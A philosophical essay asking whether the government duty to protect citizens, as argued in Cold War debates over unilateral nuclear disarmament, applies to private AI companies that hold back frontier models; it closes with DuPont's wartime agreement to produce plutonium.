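# Whether governments' security duties in the ethics of nuclear disarmament apply to private AI companies

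## The question, and the two kinds of actor it compares

Governments have a duty to protect their people from outside attack and domination. In Cold War debates over nuclear weapons, this duty was the basis of a main argument against unilateral disarmament, in which a country gives up its nuclear weapons without any assurance that its rivals will do the same. On this view, a government may not risk its citizens' safety to avoid doing wrong itself. People now make a similar argument about artificial intelligence, that the builder of the most capable systems should not hold back because a hostile country may then pull ahead. But that builder is usually a private company with owners and competitors, and no electorate has charged it with defending anyone.

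### Nuclear deterrence and the 1980s dispute

Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison (2023), in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, describe deterrence as preventing an attack by threatening the attacker with losses far greater than anything he could hope to gain. This works only if the adversary believes that the victim can and would retaliate. American planners spread their warheads across submarines, bombers and land-based missiles, so that an enemy who destroyed one kind would still face the others. By 1962 US intelligence estimated that even if President Kennedy launched a successful first strike, the Soviet reply might kill 62 million Americans. Strategists called the resulting stand-off mutual assured destruction.

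Nuclear deterrence faces what the political scientist Joseph Nye, in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, calls the usability paradox. A threat that nobody could ever carry out deters nobody, so there must be some chance that the weapons will be used, whether by decision or by accident. Raising that chance makes nuclear war more likely, but if it falls far enough, a conventional war starts to look safe to an aggressor.

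By the early 1980s many people thought the risk of nuclear war was intolerable. Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan, and millions of people joined protests for a freeze on nuclear arsenals. Scott Sagan's *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* (2023) describes the breadth of the debate. Helen Caldicott and Jonathan Schell wrote popular books arguing that complete disarmament in the near term was a moral imperative. The American Catholic bishops, in a 1983 pastoral letter, accepted deterrence on strict conditions and only as a stage on the way to disarmament. Two years later, philosophers and political scientists debated the question in a special issue of the journal *Ethics*.

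In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan (1986) sets out a numbered argument for acting alone. He argues that nuclear war would be a far greater evil than Soviet domination, both for people now alive and, above all, for the generations who might never exist. Deterrence very probably prevents domination, but it also carries a significant risk of war, even within thirty years. If the United States relied on non-nuclear defence instead, the risk of war would fall and the risk of domination would rise, though not by significantly more. McMahan then applies a general principle. A policy that makes a very bad outcome less likely is better, even if it makes a much less bad one more likely, as long as the rise is not significantly greater than the fall and no other ill effects outweigh the benefit.

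Suppose, using invented figures, that keeping the arsenal means a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war and a 2 per cent chance of domination, while disarming means 3 per cent and 9 per cent. Disarming cuts the risk of war by seven points and raises the risk of domination by seven, and since war is the worse outcome, disarming is better. But if the chance of war under deterrence were only 1 per cent, disarming could cut it by at most one point while still adding seven to the risk of domination, and the argument would no longer hold. This is why McMahan spends pages on the ways deterrence might fail, from false alarms to the spread of weapons to new countries. He claims only that unilateral disarmament would be better than the American policy of the day, and leaves open that a small arsenal, kept only to deter a nuclear attack, might be better than both.

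Nye rejects the step about probabilities. He argues that unreciprocated moves could embolden an aggressor, and that a country that accepted Soviet rule to avoid nuclear war might suffer both. Sagan wants governments to work in good faith towards abolition, but he also opposes unilateral American disarmament. No superpower had ever disarmed alone, so neither camp could check its guesses about the probabilities.

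The actor in this debate was a government. McMahan addresses his conclusion to the United States because, he says, Western readers have a better chance of influencing it, but he notes that the reasoning applies equally to the Soviet Union. British campaigners made the same demand of their own government. The philosopher Onora O'Neill did ask, in *Who Can Endeavour Peace?*, whether the real agents of change were individuals or institutions. Private firms made much of the hardware and had their own critics, but no firm could decide whether its country would keep the bomb.

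### Who builds advanced AI, and what a company can hold back

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable AI models for 2025, from a list that the research group Epoch AI curates by hand. Companies produced 87 of them, universities one, and partnerships between the two another five. The remaining two are classed as "other", and governments have no separate category. OpenAI produced 19, Google 12 and the Chinese firm Alibaba 11. The list is not exhaustive and would not include a secret government model, but it shows a clear contrast with the Manhattan Project, which the US government ran.

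Kissinger and Allison drew that contrast in 2023, writing that governments led the development of nuclear technology whereas companies drive AI. They argued that fiercely competing companies are "certain" to give national interests too little weight. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, make the same point but say only that companies "may" do this. Their wording is safer, because Kissinger and Allison themselves later say that the leading firms recognise responsibilities to the country and to humanity as well as to shareholders, and they give no reason to be sure which will prevail.

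A frontier company, one that builds the most capable models of its time, can hold back in several ways, with different effects. It can pause the training of a more capable model while still selling its existing ones. It can also finish a model and withhold it. The Stanford report calls such models "unreleased", meaning that only the developer or partners it selects can use them. A withheld model's capability still exists, and the company may use it for its own work or have it stolen.

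A company can also sell its model but refuse a customer a particular use, such as surveillance of a population. This sort of restraint is at issue in the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It only works while the company controls the model. In 2025, 45 of the 95 notable models were available through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model running on machines the developer controls. The developer can cut those customers off. If a company has published a model's weights, the files that make it run, anyone can download and alter the model, and the company can forbid a use only through the licence.

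A company that did all of this would still have its models, so it would not be disarming in the nuclear sense. The closer parallels are the freeze that the marchers of the 1980s wanted and what Nye calls "a bomb in the basement", which he thinks carries some risk, but less than bombs on the front line. Like McMahan's disarming state, the company would have no assurance that rivals would follow, so its restraint would also be unilateral.

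Companies differ from governments in three ways: they have owners, they often have domestic competitors, and they lack a mandate. Unlike a state, a company has directors who answer to shareholders expecting a return. Governments have foreign rivals, as the United States had the Soviet Union, but if the United States had scrapped its warheads, no other American government would have kept any. When a company stops, another company in the same country would often do the work instead, so the country loses less by the restraint, but the restraint also achieves less.

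A mandate is authority, given by law or by citizens, to decide a matter on citizens' behalf. An American president has one for defence. Elections cannot be the only source of a mandate, because Soviet leaders never faced a free election, yet they were responsible for defending the Soviet people in a way that a steelworks was not.

### Reasons, duties, mandates and permissions

People who argue about companies and national security tend to use these words interchangeably. A non-political example helps. A swimmer is drowning off a public beach, and both a passer-by and the lifeguard see him.

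The fact that a man will otherwise die counts in favour of going in, so both have a reason to do it. Anybody able to help has that reason, which can be strong or weak and can be outweighed by other reasons.

A duty is stricter than a reason, because someone who fails in a duty without a good excuse does wrong. If the water is calm and the passer-by swims well, he probably has a duty to attempt the rescue, since most people think that everyone owes others an easy rescue. The lifeguard's duty goes further. An article in The Philosophers' Magazine describes a rough sea in which a rescuer has one chance in five of surviving and one in ten of saving a drowning child. According to the article, anyone who stays ashore has a good excuse unless he has taken on the responsibility of lifeguard for that stretch of shore. Perhaps no job obliges someone to accept those odds, but a lifeguard's job surely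 obliges him to accept worse odds than a stranger must.

The lifeguard has a special duty, which he owes to particular people because of a role or relationship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Special Obligations* contrasts such obligations with natural duties, which people owe to all persons simply as persons. Courts have also come to recognize duties based on relationships. The law article *Duty to Rescue* quotes an American court's 1980 remark that judges had been eroding the general rule that nobody has to help another person in distress, making exceptions where the parties had some relationship.

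The lifeguard also has a mandate. The town appointed him, and he can order people out of the water or close the beach. If the passer-by were an Olympic swimmer, much faster than the lifeguard, he would have a stronger reason to dive in, and might well have a duty to, but he still could not close the beach. Being most able to help does not put him in charge. This is directly relevant to AI companies, which Kissinger and Allison judged to be far ahead of any comparable government effort.

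A permission is weaker than any of these. An act is permissible if doing it breaks no duty. When the sea is rough, the passer-by may try the rescue or stay on the beach, and he needs nobody's authority for either. So a company's lack of a mandate to defend the country does not imply that it does wrong by building a powerful model or by stopping.

Neither the passer-by nor the lifeguard may pull a child off her float in deep water and let her drown, even if that is the only way to reach the swimmer in time. The lifeguard's post gives him more duties to swimmers, but it does not permit him to sacrifice other people to fulfil them. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, make the same distinction. They hold that a person owes the duties of a special relationship only to those who stand in it, whereas the constraint against unjust killing protects everyone. A constraint of this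 kind is a prohibition that applies to people whatever their role.

Prohibitions played a large part in the nuclear debate, where they applied to governments. McMahan (1985), in *Deterrence and Deontology*, reconstructs what was perhaps the most widely accepted moral objection to deterrence. The objection is that it would be wrong to use nuclear weapons in the ways deterrence has to threaten, such as destroying a city, and that it is wrong to intend, even conditionally, what it would be wrong to do. Since a credible deterrent rests on such a conditional intention, deterrence is wrong even if the weapons are never used. McMahan opposed deterrence on other grounds and thought this a bad argument against it, but he found the first premise plausible. He cites Graham Leonard, then Bishop of London, as someone who appeared to reject that premise, believing that mass killing with nuclear weapons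 could be morally acceptable as a way of exercising responsibility in a fallen world.

### Invoking and disregarding national security

A national-security reason counts in favour of an act because the act would make a country's people safer from serious threats. A company might want to use such a reason in two ways, and each raises its own question.

A company might invoke the reason, that is, offer it to others to justify what it does. For example, a company under pressure to pause might say that it cannot because China would not. The question is whether it may justify itself this way. In the beach example, the company is like a passer-by who takes a stranger's boat and shouts that he is going to save a swimmer. People will want to know whether there is a swimmer and whether the boat will reach him, and the owner may add that nobody asked his permission.

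The company might instead disregard the reason, either by holding back when officials warn that the country needs the work or by turning a government down. Is that permissible? "Disregard" can mean three things here. The passer-by might never look at the water, and so never consider the drowning man. He might look but judge the reason to help outweighed, because he cannot leave the two small children he is minding at the edge of the surf. Or he might refuse a lifeguard's order to go in.

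A company may care a great deal about the country's safety and still refuse a demand that officials base on it, because it thinks the demanded use would make nobody safer or because the use falls under a prohibition. Another company may comply with every request from the defence ministry without ever considering the country's safety. Accusing a firm of ignoring national security is the wrong criticism if the firm weighed it before refusing an order.

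The comparison between governments and companies concerns the structure of an argument about duties, so it does not require AI to be a weapon like the bomb. The nuclear argument starts from a role (this government must protect these people), adds a danger (giving up its weapons unilaterally would expose them), and concludes that the government may not give them up. One can put a company in the government's place and see which steps still hold, even though a language model differs from a warhead in many respects. A table in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) lists nine similarities between the two technologies and nine differences, one of which is private-sector leadership. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) goes further, arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon and has no scarce ingredient like plutonium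 for anyone to control. This is an objection to governing AI through copies of the nuclear agencies, and it mostly does not affect the argument about duties. However, the article also points out that AI's strategic value rises by degrees, whereas a state either has a nuclear weapon or lacks one. Anyone who says that a company's pause would expose the country therefore has to say by how much.

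## The argument from a government's duty to protect its citizens

Written out in full, the case against disarming alone runs like this:

1. A government has a duty to protect the people it governs from outside attack and domination.
2. It holds their safety in trust, so it may not give that safety up for the sake of its own moral scruples.
3. If it gave up its nuclear weapons alone, it would expose them to attack or domination.
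4. So it may not disarm alone, unless a weightier duty forbids it to keep the weapons.

No single author states all four steps in this form. The steps come from writers who disagreed about much else, some of whom never meant to defend nuclear weapons. But people who run nuclear forces still reason this way. In *Morality and Nuclear Weapons*, a collection of essays by officials, weapons scientists and scholars, Roberts (2023) describes one camp that sees deterrence as a moral obligation that "follows from the duty to protect". The opposing camp thinks the likely effects of nuclear war make both the weapons and deterrence immoral. Roberts, who worked on nuclear policy at the Pentagon from 2009 to 2013, complains that the two camps barely engage with each other.

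One reason may be that critics of deterrence reject different steps of the argument. Some regard nuclear weapons as instruments of murder, and they can demand disarmament even while agreeing that it would be dangerous. Others expect deterrence to end in war and deny that disarming is the more dangerous course, so a reply to one group does not answer the other.

### Where the duty comes from

The oldest ground for the first step is that rulers receive their power to protect their citizens. Hobbes writes in *Leviathan* (1651) that the sovereign's duty is to serve the purpose for which people trusted him with power, namely "the safety of the people". He argues that people who want to live in peace appoint one man or an assembly to act for all of them. In the modernised wording of *The Sovereign*, each of them must "own and acknowledge himself to be the author" of what that ruler does for the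 common peace and safety.

Hobbes uses "safety" to mean both staying alive and having the comforts that people earn by lawful work without harming the state. The sovereign must provide it through sound policy for the whole population, and has to look after individuals only when they complain of an injury. This account is awkward for modern use because the sovereign answers only to God for how well he does this, so subjects who think he has gambled with their lives can't call him to account.

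Goodin (1988), in *What is so special about our fellow countrymen?*, argues that people's special duties to their compatriots are a way of carrying out duties that everyone owes to everyone. Some of these general duties are carried out better when particular agents are responsible for particular people, and national boundaries are one way of assigning that responsibility. His argument does not depend on a contract between ruler and ruled.

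In the beach example, if six lifeguards all watch the whole beach, a swimmer may drown while each assumes that another has seen her. So the town assigns each lifeguard a stretch. Swimmers at the east and west ends have an equal claim to rescue, but the lifeguard at the east end must watch over the swimmers there. If he leaves, they may be worse off than if the beach had never been divided, because the other five lifeguards are watching their own stretches. A government that stopped defending its people would leave them in a similar position, since other governments have their own people to look after.

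The American Catholic bishops' 1983 letter drew on the just war tradition, in which a nation has both a right and a duty to defend itself against unjust aggression. All three accounts place the duty on governments, but they differ on whether it can fall on anyone else. Hobbes bases the duty on a grant of power, while Goodin bases it on an assignment that people can change when it stops serving its purpose.

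### The trustee argument

The second step of the argument explains why a government with a duty to protect people may not risk their safety for a good cause. Hans Morgenthau, the best-known American realist of the Cold War, gave this step its classic form. Realists hold that states act, and should act, on their interests, defined in terms of power. In *Six Principles of Political Realism*, Morgenthau (1978) allows an individual to live by the maxim "let justice be done, even if the world perish", but denies that a state may adopt it on behalf of "those who are in its care". Someone who dies for a principle gives up his own life, but an official who lets the country fall for a principle gives up other people's lives. Morgenthau quotes Lincoln's distinction between his "official duty" and his "personal wish".

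Morgenthau says that both individuals and states must judge political action by universal moral principles, and he counts national survival as one of them. He considers the highest virtue in politics to be prudence, which he defines as weighing the consequences of the alternatives.

Seven years later George Kennan, the diplomat whose ideas shaped the American policy of containing the Soviet Union, made the same point by comparing governments with lawyers and doctors. In *Morality and Foreign Policy*, Kennan (1985) wrote that a government "is an agent, not a principal". It must serve the interests of the society it represents, which he listed as military security, the integrity of its political life and the well-being of its people. It must not serve the moral impulses of some of its members, just as a lawyer or doctor may not interfere with the conscience of a client or patient. He argued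 that anyone who takes on the job of governing accepts that the country should be secure, so a government needs no moral justification for pursuing security.

Much of the trustee argument's appeal comes from the comparison with lawyers, but the comparison also shows the argument's limits. A lawyer must defend even a client he finds repellent as well as he can, but he may not bribe a juror, even if the client will otherwise hang. Like the lifeguard's post, his role gives him extra duties without adding to the means he may use. The client can't authorise the bribe either, because he has no right to bribe jurors himself. So even if a government may not sacrifice its citizens to its own preferences, it doesn't follow that it may do anything to keep them safe.

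Morgenthau's and Kennan's examples are also milder than the case of nuclear weapons. Both mainly had in mind governments that wanted to condemn or punish other countries' wrongs. Morgenthau's example is a state that lets its disapproval of an infringement of liberty get in the way of successful policy. Kennan spends much of his article attacking the American habit of reproving foreign governments for what they do at home. A government may do nothing wrong by staying silent about another country's crimes to avoid endangering its own people, but a government that burns another country's city is itself killing people.

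Kennan recognized this difference later in the same article, where he writes that some of the strongest moral imperatives are negative and gives the Ten Commandments as the best illustration. He thinks the most significant opportunities for morality in American foreign policy lie in avoiding certain actions. This view is compatible with the "unless" in the fourth step.

He also says a government is immune from moral reproach only if it conceives of national security "reasonably, not extravagantly". In the nuclear age, he says, security can never be more than relative, and it depends on rivals' intentions as well as their capabilities. A government that treats its own security needs as legitimate but not those of other countries is open to reproach again. So the duty to protect does not justify every weapon that generals ask for.

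The argument is also weaker when the citizens share the moral objection to nuclear threats. If most of them voted in a referendum to risk occupation rather than threaten to destroy foreign cities, it is hard to see why the government should not follow their decision, as a lawyer normally follows a client who knowingly refuses a line of defence. But children have no vote, and the outvoted minority never agreed, yet they would run the same risk as everyone else. The trustee argument is therefore a stronger objection to an official who acts on his private conscience than to an electorate's decision.

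### When a whole community may perish

In war, protecting citizens may mean killing people who have done nothing to deserve it. Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, thinks that the rules protecting civilians hold in the ordinary crises of war, even when an army is losing. He allows an exception, which he calls a supreme emergency, only when the danger is both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind.

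Walzer develops the exception in response to Stanley Baldwin, the British politician, who wrote in 1932 that a man with his back to the wall will use any weapon he has, whatever he has promised. Walzer replies that individuals do not always strike at innocent people to save themselves, and that they often have a duty to accept the risk and perhaps to die. Whether anyone can demand the same of leaders, who act for their countrymen, depends on what defeat would bring. Losing a province or paying an indemnity would not justify breaking the rules, but the threat of enslavement or extermination might. Leaders might sacrifice themselves to uphold the moral law, he writes, but they "cannot sacrifice their countrymen". This is the most extreme form of the trustee argument, and Walzer accepts it "not without hesitation and worry".

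He also shows how easily leaders claim the exception too early. In 1939 Winston Churchill, then in charge of the Royal Navy, wanted to lay mines in the waters of neutral Norway to stop shipments of iron ore to Germany, and he called Britain's position a supreme emergency. Walzer rejects the claim because the Allied armies had not yet fought a battle and the British were hoping for a quick victory. Britain laid the mines on 8 April 1940. Germany invaded Norway the next day and occupied it. Walzer thinks the real emergency began that summer, after the fall of France, and lasted until the summer of 1942. Before then, Britain could at most have made its fight against Nazism less risky by harming innocent people, and he says this is not permitted, however just the fight.

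The International Court of Justice came close to the same idea in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The judges found that the threat or use of such weapons would generally break the law of armed conflict, but they could not conclude definitively whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. They split seven to seven on this finding, and the president's casting vote carried it.

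The Court wrote of the survival of a state, whereas Walzer wrote of peoples enslaved or massacred. A state can end without its people suffering either fate. Czechoslovakia ceased to exist in 1993, and nobody died as a result. A government owes its duty to protect to people, so the end of a state matters to that duty only so far as the people suffer from it or lose something they value. Walzer would count the loss of their freedom to live as a community.

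### Whether a prohibition outweighs the duty

Three Roman Catholic scholars, John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez, made the most determined attack on the fourth step in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987), though they accepted nearly everything before it. In a sympathetic review, *Thou Shalt Not Do Nuclear Murder, Nor Intend To*, the philosopher Hanink explains that they insist on a duty to defend democratic institutions and believe that the West had no effective defence without nuclear weapons. According to a reviewer in The New York Review of Books, they expected disarmament to lead at best to "Finlandization", in which a country keeps its independence in form while deferring to Moscow, and at worst to the fate of Poland or Czechoslovakia. They nevertheless called on the West to disarm at once, whatever the Soviet Union did.

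Their reason is that someone with a serious responsibility "can be morally barred from using the only available means to fulfill it". They give the example of doctors, who have a duty to care for patients with permanent kidney failure but may not save them by taking organs from people whose kidneys work, even when no other remedy exists. If the patients die, the doctors have not failed in their duty, because it never included taking those organs.

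They argue that a nuclear deterrent falls under the same sort of prohibition because it involves a conditional intention to kill the innocent, meaning those who do not directly contribute to wrongful aggression. A bank robber who takes a hostage does not want to shoot her and expects the guards to hold back, but he has still resolved to kill her if they attack.

The three argue that a government cannot escape the prohibition by bluffing, because deterrence depends on tens of thousands of people. Even if a president has privately decided never to give the order, the submarine crews must really intend to fire if he does. The prohibition therefore applies to many people besides heads of government. They think elected officials should oppose bills that maintain the deterrent and military personnel should refuse orders to maintain it, but ordinary citizens may still pay their taxes and vote for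 candidates who support it. Hanink finds this last permission too lenient.

In his lecture *Radical Thoughts on Nuclear Deterrence*, Grisez, one of the three, shows how narrow their objection is. He says people can be morally required to use deadly force to defend others. He sees nothing wrong with deterrence as such, since a father who may shoot a kidnapper may also threaten to. He even allows that a nuclear weapon might legitimately be used to destroy an invading fleet. He objects only to the resolve to kill millions of harmless people.

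In the same lecture, Grisez writes that it is better to suffer Soviet domination in this world than eternal punishment in the next, a remark that seems to invite Morgenthau's rebuke. Citizens who do not share his faith could reasonably object to officials who gave up the country's freedom to save souls. But the kidney comparison does not depend on this remark. A surgeon who leaves a healthy man's kidneys in place respects his claim not to be cut open, and it would be odd to say that she is putting her own scruples before her patients. In the nuclear case, the inhabitants of the target cities hold the corresponding claim. Under the second step, a government must not sacrifice its citizens' safety for its own moral comfort, but that step does not address whether the government owes anything to the people of Moscow.

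Walzer says that individuals may not attack innocent people even to save their own lives, and that they may attack only their attackers. He thinks communities have larger prerogatives in an emergency, though he admits he may not be able to say why. One possible reason is that a few die to save many, but he doubts this because it would give large nations more rights than small ones. In the end he says that people can live in a world where individuals are sometimes murdered, but that a world where entire peoples are enslaved or massacred is "literally unbearable".

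The New York Review's critic calls Walzer's exception immensely persuasive but rejects it. He argues that if leaders may kill the innocent whenever the danger is great enough, then consequences decide what is right. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez believed that they had refuted this doctrine, consequentialism, and the critic thinks that Walzer's exception fails with it. This inference is too quick, because one can hold that the innocent have a right to life which no ordinary gain outweighs, and also that this right gives way when an entire people would otherwise perish. Anyone who holds this position must still explain where the line falls and why, but they need not accept that the act with the best total result is always right.

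A more damaging problem for Walzer's defence of deterrence is his own first condition, that the danger must be imminent. Nuclear arsenals stood ready for decades, and in most of those years no attack was imminent. Walzer responds by treating supreme emergency as a permanent condition of the nuclear age. But he rejected the same kind of reasoning when Churchill wanted to mine Norway's waters, on the ground that a government may not endanger innocent people merely to lower its own risks. A defender of deterrence can reply that the mines endangered Norwegians at once, whereas a threat that works harms nobody. That reply is fairly strong as long as the threat works.

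Nye accepts deterrence under certain conditions, and his argument does not rely on an emergency. The first condition, which bears most directly on the duty to protect, is that self-defence is "a just but limited cause". This rules out ideological crusades, though he thinks it covers the defence of allies. The other conditions are that governments should never treat nuclear weapons as normal weapons, should minimise harm to innocent people, and should reduce both the near-term risk of nuclear war and, over time, their reliance on the weapons. He answers those who want clean hands that dirty ones are better than "a purity that leads to having no hands at all".

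Nye also discusses the theologian Paul Ramsey's comparison of deterrence to tying babies to car bumpers so that people would drive more carefully. Nye finds the comparison inaccurate because citizens under deterrence do not suffer the anxiety that the babies would. This answers only part of the objection, since most people would still think it wrong to tie a sleeping baby, who feels no anxiety, to a bumper. Finnis and his colleagues would say that the wrong lies in the drivers' willingness to use the baby this way.

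The American bishops never quite chose between these positions. In 1976 they wrote that it is wrong even to threaten civilians as part of a strategy of deterrence. In 1983 they again rejected any intention to kill the innocent, but conditionally accepted deterrence. In *The Logic of Deterrence*, the British philosopher Anthony Kenny discusses a similar view held by Cardinal Basil Hume, who admitted that it looked contradictory to forbid all use of nuclear weapons while accepting deterrence. Kenny thinks the position can be made consistent. A deterrent is meant to influence an adversary's reasoning before an attack, and if it fails, retaliation cannot make it succeed. A government could therefore keep its missiles and resolve never to fire them, though an adversary who learned of this might no longer be deterred.

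### Whether keeping the weapons protects the citizens

The third step covers only the danger of giving up the weapons. Keeping them also exposes citizens to attack, and a government that has a duty to protect them has to compare the two dangers.

Lackey (1985), in *Immoral Risks*, summarises his utilitarian argument from three years earlier, which judges policies by their total consequences. A nuclear war between two armed powers would kill far more people than a one-sided attack on a disarmed country, so deterrence saves lives on balance only if it makes war less likely by a still larger factor. Lackey did not believe that it did. He counted human lives wherever they were lost. Officials who owe protection to Americans first would have to count differently, because the victims of a one-sided attack would be mostly American, whereas those of a two-sided war would come from both countries.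 The comparison might still favour disarming, but Lackey's result does not show that.

McMahan argues that nuclear war would be worse for the protected population than Soviet rule. He thinks most people in the United States and its allies would probably find life under Soviet rule worth living, as most people already living under it did. Those who would rather die could still choose death, he writes, whereas people who preferred to live would have no such choice in a nuclear war. He also cites the historian Michael Howard's view that any American regime after such a war would inevitably be authoritarian, so the survivors would lose the freedoms that the deterrent was supposed to protect.

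If McMahan is right about this and about the probabilities, the duty to protect supports disarmament, and so does the trustee argument. "Better dead than red" expresses a moral ideal as much as any pacifist slogan does, although people who quoted Morgenthau against the peace movement assumed that the campaigners were the ones putting conscience before safety. A government that accepted a higher chance of nuclear war because it thought living under communism would be shameful would be sacrificing its citizens to a principle of its own. Kenny remarks that the inhabitants of Warsaw were already suffering what a defeated West would suffer. He asks whether anyone believed, even in the worst days of martial law, that they wanted the West to end their agony with a nuclear bomb.

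Kenny argues that a government which uses nuclear weapons despite foreseeing retaliation shares responsibility for that retaliation, though the main responsibility lies with the aggressor. He was answering some defenders of the deterrent, who said that if the West used nuclear weapons in a limited way against an invasion and the Soviet Union then destroyed Western cities, the Soviet Union alone would be responsible. They argued that a woman has no absolute duty to submit to rape, even if she believes that resisting will bring more violence. Kenny's view must be right for a protector. A bodyguard who starts a gunfight in a crowded room shares responsibility if his client is killed, even if the other man fired the fatal shot.

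The rape comparison also goes wrong because the woman who resists risks her own life, while a government that resists risks the lives of its citizens. Morgenthau built his argument on this difference.

A sound version of the third step would say that disarming unilaterally would leave citizens in greater danger overall than keeping the weapons. That is harder to establish than the original. The New York Review's critic thought that Finnis, Boyle and Grisez overrated the danger from Moscow, because a state struggling to manage Poland would hardly want to run Western Europe. He called the collapse of Soviet society a real possibility that nobody should count on. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, and in hindsight he judged its weakness well. But a disarmed West might still have been unsafe, because a weak state with a monopoly on nuclear weapons could have used them for blackmail.

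Nye advises that when a good result depends on a long chain of uncertain events, one should have a reasonable prospect of success before acting. For a trustee who doesn't know the probabilities, this advice applies to keeping nuclear weapons as well as to giving them up, because keeping them safely requires every warning system to work and every leader to stay calm for as long as the arsenals exist. The advice counts against disarming only if one assumes that carrying on as before does not count as acting. McMahan leaves open the option of a small arsenal, which a cautious trustee might well prefer to either a large arsenal or none. A government's duty to protect its people could thus require it to give up most of its warheads but forbid it to give up the last few.

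### Foreigners and future people

A government owes the duty to protect only to the people it governs, though it still owes foreigners what everyone owes to everyone. On Goodin's account, states also have a duty to help people whom no state protects, such as refugees, because the purpose of assigning protectors is to ensure that everyone has one. A policy that protects one country's citizens by putting everyone else's at much greater risk is therefore hard to defend, because it defeats that purpose. Hobbes gives no such reason for restraint, since his sovereign received power from his own subjects to keep them safe.

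Adversaries have a claim under Kennan's proviso, and prudence is often another reason to consider their interests. Hanink gives the example of President Reagan's plan in the 1980s for a shield against missiles. The Soviet Union would fear that an America safe from retaliation could strike first, even though a shield sounds purely protective. Michael May, a former director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, writes in the collection edited by Roberts that each side in the Cold War had to consider how secure the other felt, because deterrence could keep the peace only if both could live with it. He says that choosing the most effective policy is a necessary part of a government's responsibility to its own people, but he doubts that it is enough to make the policy moral.

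People in neutral countries are the hardest case for this argument. They receive none of the protection, have no vote on the policy, and might die of the fallout. Walzer says of neutral Norway that the justice of Britain's cause did not entitle the British to kill Norwegians or risk their lives, unless the Norwegians had somehow lost their rights. Outside a supreme emergency, the same reasoning would seem to count against any policy that carries a serious chance of poisoning people in Brazil or India for the sake of American security. But almost everything a government does imposes some small risk on outsiders, and neither Walzer nor Kennan says how much risk is acceptable.

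McMahan counts everyone's interests, wherever and whenever they live, so his argument goes beyond a government's duty to protect its citizens. Someone could accept that duty but reject his argument on the ground that an American president is not a trustee for mankind. But it is harder to exclude future Americans from the duty. Walzer describes a political community as people who share a way of life that their ancestors developed and that they will pass on to their children. If communal survival makes a government's duty so weighty, the duty must extend to members who have not been born.

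Both nuclear war and foreign domination threaten those future members. McMahan thinks ensuring that later generations exist is considerably more important than ensuring that, if they do, they are free of Soviet rule. Nye says that the living owe them roughly equal access to values such as life and liberty, which requires a high chance of survival but not the absence of all risk. He wants to avoid large risks of either war or lost freedom. In favour of McMahan's ranking, a people can recover from foreign domination but not from being wiped out. The Polish communists lost power in 1989, after some four decades, and Poles born since then have grown up outside Soviet domination. But a government deciding in 1986 could not have known that Soviet rule would end so soon, and Nye would add that disarming unilaterally might have led to war anyway.

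### Why the duty fell on governments

All these writers were talking about governments. Four features of governments explain why the duty landed there, and the features can come apart.

The second step of the argument depends on authorisation, because a trustee must have been entrusted with something. Hobbes's subjects entrust their common safety to a ruler by appointing him to act for them. In practice most people never explicitly agreed to this, and a government's authority rests on law and general acceptance. Without some authority of this kind, an actor might have power over people's safety but would not be acting for them.

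Another feature is accountability to the people protected. Kennan's lawyer and doctor have clients who can dismiss or sue them. An American president faces voters, Congress and the courts. The duty can exist without accountability, since Hobbes's sovereign has the duty and answers only to God. But accountability gives citizens some reason to trust the government's estimate of the dangers. Accountability works poorly for nuclear policy in one respect, because the worst kind of failure might leave no voters to punish anyone.

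The state's near-monopoly of the means of defence matters most to the third step. A state does not let its citizens raise private armies, so they depend on the one it maintains. An American who disagreed with a decision to disarm could not have bought a deterrent, and the private contractors that built parts of the arsenal had no authority to keep or fire it. If six bodies in the United States had each held an arsenal large enough to deter Moscow, any one of them could have scrapped its arsenal without leaving anyone much more exposed. Kennan makes a related point when he writes that "without the power to compel change, there is no responsibility for its absence".

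Finally, a government is responsible for all of its citizens' interests together. Hobbes counts the comforts of life as part of safety, and Kennan lists well-being and the integrity of political life beside military security. The choice between keeping nuclear weapons and giving them up trades the risk of war against the risk of domination. A general staff ordered only to prevent defeat will tend to ask for more missiles, and a treasury will tend to ask for fewer, but a government has to weigh the two risks against each other and against everything else its people need.

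Kennan applies his restrictions to the reactions of the US government, a limit that follows from these features. He says that individual Americans, private organisations and the media "may think and say what they like". He had in mind their opinions about wrongs committed abroad, and he did not discuss private organisations whose own decisions could weaken or strengthen the country's defences.

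## What was asked of the companies that built nuclear weapons

In 1984, while philosophers were debating what governments owed their citizens, thousands of American firms made parts for nuclear weapons, according to the campaigner Kelle Louaillier in Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Compelling a Corporation to End Its Involvement in Nuclear Weapons Production*. A few ran plants and laboratories for the government. Their executives had to explain why a private firm should do this work, and outsiders asked some of them to stop.

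### Why DuPont and AT&T agreed

In the autumn of 1942 General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge of the Manhattan Project, asked the chemical company DuPont to take over the production of plutonium for the bomb. According to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*, he told its executives on 31 October that no other company could do the job and that the outcome of the war might depend on their answer. They hesitated because the physics was far outside the company's experience and it was already short of the engineers the project would need. After a week's review of the research, they thought the odds of regular production by 1945 were poor, even on favourable assumptions.

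Groves then assured them that President Roosevelt considered the work vital. Crawford Greenewalt, a DuPont manager who later became the company's president, recalled in an account by the Nuclear Museum that after this "it became a question of patriotic duty to do it". DuPont built and ran the reactors at Hanford, in Washington State. The government paid the costs, kept the patents and promised to cover any losses, and DuPont took a fee of one dollar. The company had made 40 per cent of the Allies' smokeless powder in the First World War, and critics afterwards called it "merchants of death". Its leaders feared being called that again.

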